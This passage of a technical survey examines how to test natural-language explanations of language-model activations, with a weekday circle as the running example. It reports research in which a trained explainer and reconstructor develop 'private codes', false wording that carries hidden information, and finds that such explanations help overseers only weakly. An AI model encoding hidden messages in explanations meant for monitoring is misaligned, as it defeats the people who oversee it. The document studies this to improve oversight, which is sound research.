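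Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested whether individual claims in an explanation matter to the reconstruction. Dingeto took explanations from the released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B and replaced 1,517 specific claims with false alternatives, one at a time. A claim counted as grounded if replacing it lowered the reconstruction score by more than a threshold. The score was based on the cosine between the real and rebuilt vectors, with 0 as chance and 1 as perfect, and the unedited explanations averaged 0.84. Only 4.2%, 2.1% and 1.6% of the claims were grounded at thresholds of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10, respectively.

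Dingeto calls the figure of about 2% a lower bound because the test isn't very sensitive. In a control, a related test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. The weekday example shows how a correct claim could fail. If the plane holds 2% of the variance and the rebuilt point starts in the right place, changing "Tuesday" to "Wednesday" lowers the FVE of the whole vector by 0.015, compared with 0.75 inside the plane. The 0.015 drop is small even compared with Dingeto's lowest threshold, though his score and the FVE are not on quite the same scale.

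Low sensitivity is probably only part of the reason. Dingeto also trained probes to recover facts directly from the activation vectors, and they recovered specific facts about a third as accurately as the general topic. Many details in the explanations may therefore be absent from the activation. Recovering a weekday at its own token should be easier than recovering a name from several sentences earlier.

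Dingeto found a different failure in small artificial tasks where the true content of every activation was known. In all five standard training runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstructor still relied on. Switching to an independently trained reconstructor exposed these codes: the share of coded claims that were grounded fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims stayed grounded.

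An edit test that checks only how far the point moves could miss a private code for weekdays. If the explainer and reconstructor always used the name of the day three places later, changing "Friday" to "Saturday" would still move the point by one day, as it should. The researcher also has to check where the point starts, and repeat the test with an independent reconstructor.

Evidence of private codes in autoencoders for real models is only limited. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly. Denamganaï swapped in a reconstructor from a different model family, which performed as well as the original on explanations for Qwen2.5-7B but worse on those for Gemma-3-12B.

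Researchers can also edit the vector and check how the text changes. Blasi Núñez and colleagues added and subtracted activation vectors to form analogies like "king − man + woman", then gave the results to the verbalizers of four models. At the position of the word itself, 80–87% of the explanations contained the word that completed the analogy. This shows that the text responds to directions in activation space, but simple addition is the wrong test for a circle. "Tuesday − Monday + Wednesday" should give Thursday, but on an ideal circle it points to 108.8°, only 6° past Wednesday. A researcher would have to rotate the weekday part of the vector instead and check whether the day in the explanation changes to match.

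### Ranking the right day against rivals

The training loss compares each rebuilt vector with one target and doesn't measure whether the explanation would fit a rival description just as well. Denamganaï argues that the explanations may therefore fail an overseer, who has to tell a true account from a similar false one.

To test this, Denamganaï used 96 real conversations for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma-3-12B. For each, a language model wrote a short true account of some aspect of the conversation, then edited it into eight alternatives, each with one or two false claims. Several judges, each given different evidence, ranked the accounts. A judge's gain is 0% if its evidence helps no more than shuffled evidence, and 100% if it ranks the true account first every time.

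When the rivals were accounts of other conversations, judges using the explanation or the activation gained 58–74% for Qwen. Against the edited rivals, a language model reading the explanation gained only 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, compared with 92–100% when it read the conversation itself. Judges based on the reconstructor gained about 18% for Qwen and at most 28% for Gemma, and had no significant gain once the true account was paraphrased. The explanations thus carry enough information to identify the conversation but not to settle most of its details.

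These results cover claims that can be confirmed or refuted from the conversation, and for such claims reading the conversation is always at least as informative as reading the explanation. The results don't measure how well the explanations convey positions on a curve. But the design suits days of the week well, because the other six days can serve as the alternatives to any given day.

A researcher could write seven versions of an explanation that differ only in the day, and rebuild a vector from each. The version with the right day should give the vector closest to the original activation. By chance, this would happen one time in seven. If the edits move the rebuilt vector only within the plane, the error outside the plane is the same for all seven versions and doesn't affect their ranking. The ranking can therefore detect the day even when the plane holds only 2% of the variance. On a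 circle, the two neighbouring days should rank next, and the two days three places away should rank last.

### Invented details

Many of the claims in these explanations are false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to compare the claims with the input text, and found that general themes were more often correct than names or quotations. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, one explanation named a source that the passage didn't mention. The rate of false claims stayed about the same during training. Deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, advises looking for themes and confirming them with other methods.

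That advice is awkward to apply to angles or positions on a curve, because they depend on specific details such as "Tuesday" within a theme such as "days of the week".

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, studied how the false claims arise. They retrained the autoencoders on three open models and used a language model to check every claim against the source text. An index combining unsupported claims and writing defects rose with the FVE, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. The explanations also became more informative. A judge given only the explanation could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

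They trace part of the problem to the loss. If an explanation leaves several vectors possible, the best a reconstructor can do is point towards their average. For vectors of length one, the smallest expected error is

2 − 2‖μ(*z*)‖,

where μ(*z*) is the average of the vectors that remain possible after reading *z*. Suppose the vector is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A text that narrows this to left or right is informative, but the average is zero both before and after, so the error stays at 2.

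The same problem occurs in the weekday plane. The average of the seven days is the centre of the circle, so "some day of the week" gives the reconstructor no better guess within the plane than no text. Narrowing the possibilities from a filled disc to its edge can't lower the loss, because both have the same centre.

Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the vector along with the explanation and asks it to remove the noise. In the example with four directions, a noisy point might lie between "left" and "up", and the explanation that rules out "up" now helps. They repeat this at many noise levels and reward explanations that reduce the total error. The table shows the share of claims that the source text contradicted or did not support:

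| Model | Released version | Retrained version | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | none | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in usefulness, but well over half of its claims were still unsupported. Lek and colleagues relied on automated judges, and they caution that a richer reward does not guarantee supported claims or a faithful account of the model's computation.

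Flow-NLA would reward "some day of the week", because the reconstructor can use that text to move a noisy point towards one of seven known places. But it wouldn't reward a description of how those places are arranged. Lek and colleagues calculate that narrowing four possibilities to two gives about log 2, or 0.69 units of information. By the same reasoning, naming one of seven equally likely days gives about log 7, or 1.95 units, whether the seven points lie on a circle, on a line or in a scrambled order.

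Bazzani and Mossing addressed false claims more directly. For the last 50 training steps, they used a language model to reward verifiably true claims and penalise verifiably false ones. The share of accurate claims rose substantially, with little loss on most other tests. But when they applied the reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and full of hedges. Vagueness would be a problem for features that encode positions, because replacing "Tuesday" with "a weekday" removes the position as well as a possible error.

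Checking claims against the source text also can't validate a description of the geometry. A passage about a meeting on Tuesday contains no evidence that the model arranges the days of the week in a circle, so Lek and colleagues' judge would count a correct statement about the circle as unsupported.

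## Scoring predictions about what happens when the position is changed

The model's behaviour can provide evidence for a description of the circle, even though source texts can't confirm it. If the position on the circle determines which day the model works with, moving the activation one seventh of a turn forward should move the model's answer forward by one day. A researcher can score an explanation by how well it predicts changes like this.

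Scoring text explanations of circles by changing the position is still a proposal. Published experiments on circles and curves used known labels, and published intervention tests of text explanations changed neurons or single latents. The figures below for an ideal weekday circle are again calculated, not measured.

### Information a model contains and information it uses

A neuron can track a concept without affecting the model's answers. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) therefore tested OpenAI's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons by intervention as well as by prediction.

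For the prediction test, they sampled 300 neurons whose explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8, and collected new test sentences for each. Only 64% of the words that fitted an explanation activated its neuron, and only half of the words that activated a neuron fitted its explanation. One neuron explained as "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

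The intervention test uses prompts such as "The year after 2023 is". The researcher runs the model on the same prompt with the year 2000, copies the neuron's activation from that run into the 2023 run, and checks the answer. If the neuron encodes the year, the model should answer 2001. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of prompt pairs for which the model gives the expected answer.

Huang and colleagues found no task where changing a single neuron had this effect, so they also swapped groups of neurons with similar explanations. On most tasks, choosing neurons by their explanations worked about as well as choosing them at random. Choosing neurons whose activations followed the concept in the test prompts worked far better. So even a high simulation score is weak evidence that the model uses a neuron the way its explanation suggests.

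The same swap works for a position. A researcher could copy the weekday coordinates from a prompt about Thursday into one about Monday and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. If the answer changes to match Thursday, those coordinates encode the day. But the swap would work equally well if the days were in a scrambled order on the curve, so testing the order requires a move that the explanation specifies.

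### How the test would work

Suppose the explanation is "a seven-day circle in calendar order" and the prompt is "Two days from Monday is". The simulator reads both, along with the size of the turn, and predicts the new answer. If the turn is one seventh of the circle forward, it should predict Thursday instead of Wednesday.

The researcher uses separate texts to find the plane of the circle and which way around it is forward. The researcher then rotates the point at the word "Monday", runs the rest of the model, and records the probabilities of the seven days. With seven starting days, seven durations and six possible rotations, there are 294 predictions to check, and guessing would get one in seven right. The best comparison for each result is the model's own answer to the prompt that names the new day, because the model may get the sum wrong even without an intervention.

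A graded score can also take into account how far the probabilities move. Let Δ be the amount by which an intervention raises the logarithm of the predicted answer's probability relative to the original answer's. One possible score is

effect = (Δ(turn) − Δ(random)) / (Δ(swap) − Δ(random)).

Here "random" is a move of the same length in a randomly chosen subspace, and "swap" replaces the whole activation with the one from the prompt about the other day. A score of 0 means the turn does no better than the random move, and 1 means it works as well as the full swap.

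The random move has to match the turn in length because a big enough push in almost any direction will change the output. Matching by length tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to the plane. The researcher could instead match the two moves by how much they change the output probabilities overall, which tests whether the change goes towards the predicted day.

As with predicted angles, the test needs presence-only and shuffled explanations as controls, because the simulator may already know the order of the days.

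### Moving the day in Mistral and Llama

The experiments by Engels and colleagues come closest to this test. They asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to add one to seven days to a weekday, or one to twelve months to a month:

| Model | Weekday sums correct (of 49) | Month sums correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 represents the weekdays in a circle, but it does little better on the weekday task than guessing, which would get about 7 answers right. So a model can have the shape without being able to use it for the task.

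For the other two models, Engels and colleagues fitted a plane in which the starting days or months formed a circle. They moved the point to another day or month's place on the ideal circle and set everything outside the plane to its average over all prompts. Testing every alternative starting day or month took 294 weekday interventions and 1,584 month interventions per model. In early layers, the circle intervention changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation with that from a prompt with the alternative start. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the starting day to the final token.

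The circle intervention also usually did better than replacing the first five principal components. The five-component replacement left the rest of the activation unchanged, including any other trace of the original day. The circle intervention averaged that trace away, which may explain part of its advantage.

Their sweep over angles and radii in Mistral 7B is closer to a test of turning the circle. It indicated that the angle determines the day. Most of the 2,100 positions in the sweep lie between the days or off the circle.

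### Along the curve or straight across

A move from one day to another can follow the circle or cut across it. On the ideal circle, the straight line from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.22 radii of the centre, so the representation of the day is weak halfway along. The angle is closest to Tuesday or Wednesday for only 29% of the line's length, compared with two thirds of the arc's. If the model's behaviour depends on the curve, the two routes should produce different answers between their shared endpoints.

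Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared these routes in Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the layer 28 activations for each answer to sums with weekdays, months, letters and ages, and fitted a smooth curve *s*(*u*) through the averages, where *u* is the place along the curve. The two routes from *h*₀ to *h*₁ are

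straight: (1 − *t*)*h*₀ + *th*₁

curved: *s*((1 − *t*)*u*₀ + *tu*₁),

with *t* going from 0 to 1. They tried 50 points on each route and averaged the model's output probabilities over 16 prompts.

Along the curve, the probability moved from one day to the next in order, while along the straight line it jumped between days that aren't neighbours. According to *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a summary of the same work by Goodfire, the company behind it, the straight route also led the model to predict tokens that weren't days.

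To put a number on this, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted another curve through the model's ordinary output probabilities, with no intervention. They then measured how far the outputs along each route strayed from that curve. For two sets of probabilities *p* and *q*, the distance is −log Σ √(*p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ), which is zero if they are identical. The totals over each route were:

| Concept | Along the curve | Straight line |
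|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

They also ran the test in reverse, starting from a path through ordinary outputs and searching for activations that would produce it, without requiring those activations to lie on the fitted curve. The resulting paths followed the curve with an R² of 0.75 to 0.78 for weekdays, months and letters, and 0.47 for ages, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for straight lines. This is stronger evidence for the shape, because the search could have found a different route.

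But the results depend on the layer. Gupta and colleagues point out that layer 28 is close to the model's output, so changes there affect the answer fairly directly. When they moved the weekday point at constant speed around the circle in layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. The same happened on arithmetic prompts like those Wurgaft and colleagues had used.

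A turn of one seventh moves the answer by one day whether the feature is a continuous circle or seven states arranged in a circle, so smaller turns are needed to tell them apart. If the explanation "a continuous clock running through the week" is right, a turn of half a day should also change the time of day. Gupta and colleagues tested this with prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the point up to halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, about the same as a random move of equal length. An equally long move outside the circle, along the direction that separates early from late times, made the predicted time 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on which way the point moved. The clock explanation therefore fails in this model.

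### Why turning up one latent can't test an order

Paulo and colleagues have already scored text explanations by intervention, using one latent at a time. They strengthen a latent while the model writes, and a second language model, the scorer, judges whether the explanation fits the resulting text better than text written without the change. The score is

*S* = E[log *p*(*z* | changed text) − log *p*(*z* | ordinary text)],

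where *p*(*z* | text) is the probability that the scorer gives to the explanation *z* after reading the text, and E averages over prompts and generated texts. A very strong intervention could make the model repeat one word, which would be easy to explain. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions that change the next-token probabilities by the same average amount, measured by KL divergence.

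At layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, latents from a trained autoencoder scored higher than latents from a randomly initialised one, and real explanations scored higher than randomly assigned ones. The scores were slightly negatively correlated with fuzzing scores, so some latents are easier to explain by what they do than by the texts that activate them. For example, one latent makes the model write words about reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description.

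This method suits an explanation such as "makes the model mention Tuesday". But as with simulation scores, seven one-day explanations can all score well whatever order the days take on the circle. Giving every latent the explanation "the days lie on a circle in calendar order" wouldn't help, because a text that mentions Tuesday fits a scrambled circle just as well.

Turning up a latent also does more than rotate the point around the circle. Suppose the point starts at Monday and we add Tuesday's direction with strength 1. The angle moves only halfway to Tuesday, and the point's distance from the centre grows from 1 to 1.80. Getting within about 6° of Tuesday requires a strength of 6.3, which puts the point seven radii from the centre. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that leaving the curve in this way is one reason steering with single latents is often ineffective or brittle.

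Turning Monday's latent down and Tuesday's up would produce the right point. But the researcher would have chosen Tuesday's latent by its label, so the result would still not test whether Tuesday is next to Monday.

### Replacing a position in the ablation score

OpenAI's ablation score, which replaces a neuron's activation with its simulated value, extends more naturally to a circle. The researcher replaces the coordinates inside the feature's subspace with the simulator's predicted point and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. In the notation of the original score, this gives

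position ablation score = 1 − E[AvgJSD(*m*(*x*, *z* = *ẑ*(*x*)), *m*(*x*))] / E[AvgJSD(*m*(*x*, *z* = *z̄*), *m*(*x*))],

where *z* is the point in the subspace, *ẑ*(*x*) the predicted point after alignment, and *z̄* the average point over the weekday tokens. As before, 1 means unchanged outputs and 0 means no better than the average.

On the ideal circle, calendar order scores 1. The explanation that orders the days by twos scores 0, because the best alignment shrinks all its points to the centre. A presence-only explanation also scores 0 if the simulator adds no order of its own. Unlike the aligned R², this score penalizes an error only to the extent that it affects the model's output, so a small error between two days might not lower the score.

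The test needs texts in which the model's output depends on the day. When it hardly does, the numerator and denominator are both close to zero and the score is mostly noise. In Gupta and colleagues' sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", the seven weekday tokens together had only 0.021 of the next-token probability at the point of measurement, compared with 0.739 in weekday sums.

The most similar published test is Kantamneni and Tegmark's, in which they put points from the fitted number helix back into the model. They calculated those positions from the numbers, whereas this score would use positions that a simulator worked out from text.

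### Positions the model never uses

An intervention can change the answer by putting the model in a state that never occurs in ordinary text. The centre of the weekday circle may be such a state, and so may the arcs between the days. Gupta and colleagues measured how strongly a tiny change at each point in layer 2 affected layer 28. The effect was smallest around the seven days and larger between them. Earlier research had found low sensitivity in regions where activations normally occur, so this suggests that the arcs lie outside those regions. But Gupta and colleagues caution that low sensitivity may not identify those regions reliably. Part of the pattern also came from the model's weekday output tokens, although a weaker version remained when they excluded those tokens.

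How the researcher makes the move also matters. Setting everything outside the plane to its average, as Engels and colleagues did, removes the surrounding context. Gupta and colleagues keep it by adding only a difference:

*x* = *a* + *s*(*u*) − *c*,

where *a* is the original activation, *c* is the average for its own day, and *s*(*u*) is the target point on the curve. This keeps the activation closer to what the model normally encounters, but it also leaves any other traces of the original day in place, and these may pull the answer back. Using both versions would show whether a failure comes from the explanation or from such leftovers.

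### A circle the model doesn't add with

Even a correct prediction may support a narrower claim than the explanation makes. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 in ordinary decimal arithmetic to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It represents the months as a circle at the word "August", but it doesn't find the answer by turning that circle six places.

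Feucht and colleagues showed this by copying parts of the activation between prompts. When they copied the result of "6+8=" at layer 18 into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied from the question about August into an ordinary sum, the model answered 14 or sometimes 114. Across month questions, copies into sums gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, over 60% of the time, and never gave a month. At the final token, where the model combines the two inputs, they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

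Turning the circle at the starting day could still change the answer by one day, because it changes the day the model starts from. That would support the explanation "the model represents the starting day as a position on a circle", but not "the model adds days by moving around the circle". To test the second explanation, the researcher would have to intervene where the model does the addition. Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama-3.1-8B, so Mistral 7B may work differently.

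### When the wrong shape also works

Other interventions test only whether the subspace matters. Tiblias and colleagues added random noise to the first-layer representation of the date or time in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, inside the subspace where their chosen shape fitted best. Accuracy fell steadily on all three tasks as the noise increased, even when the subspace had only two dimensions. Noise in random subspaces had no detectable effect until those subspaces had about 100 dimensions. This is good evidence that the model needs the information in the fitted subspace, but it doesn't show that the information is arranged in a circle, because noise would also damage a line or a set of clusters.

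Turning a point in a fitted plane can be misleading too. The earlier model that gives each day its own perpendicular direction can still show a perfect calendar circle in a fitted plane. Suppose this model answers with the day that has the highest reading. If we move the point to Tuesday's place in that plane and set everything else to its average, Tuesday's reading is 0.29 above average, Monday's and Wednesday's are 0.18 above, and the other four are below, so the model answers Tuesday. If we keep turning the point, the model's answers go through the whole week in order.

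But this model has no preferred order of the days. Each of the other 359 circular orders has its own plane, and turning the point in that plane makes the model go through the days in that order. Neither a random move nor a straight line would expose the problem. The researcher has to repeat the whole procedure, including the fitting, with scrambled orders and check that they work less well.

Engels and colleagues did not include a scrambled order among the baselines for their fitted circles, and several orders could fit in five principal components. Their intervention in the plane from sparse autoencoder latents, which worked nearly as well, is more convincing on this point because that plane has only two dimensions. If the days lie in calendar order around it, no linear fit can rearrange them into a circle with a different order.

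The same question applies to the curves of Wurgaft and colleagues, because a smooth curve can pass through the seven averages in any order. But a curve that took them out of order would have to cut across the circle repeatedly, and their straight-line results suggest that such cuts produce less natural outputs. Gupta and colleagues also made a check that doesn't depend on the model's answers. For every curve they fitted, the shortest closed route through the seven averages followed calendar order.
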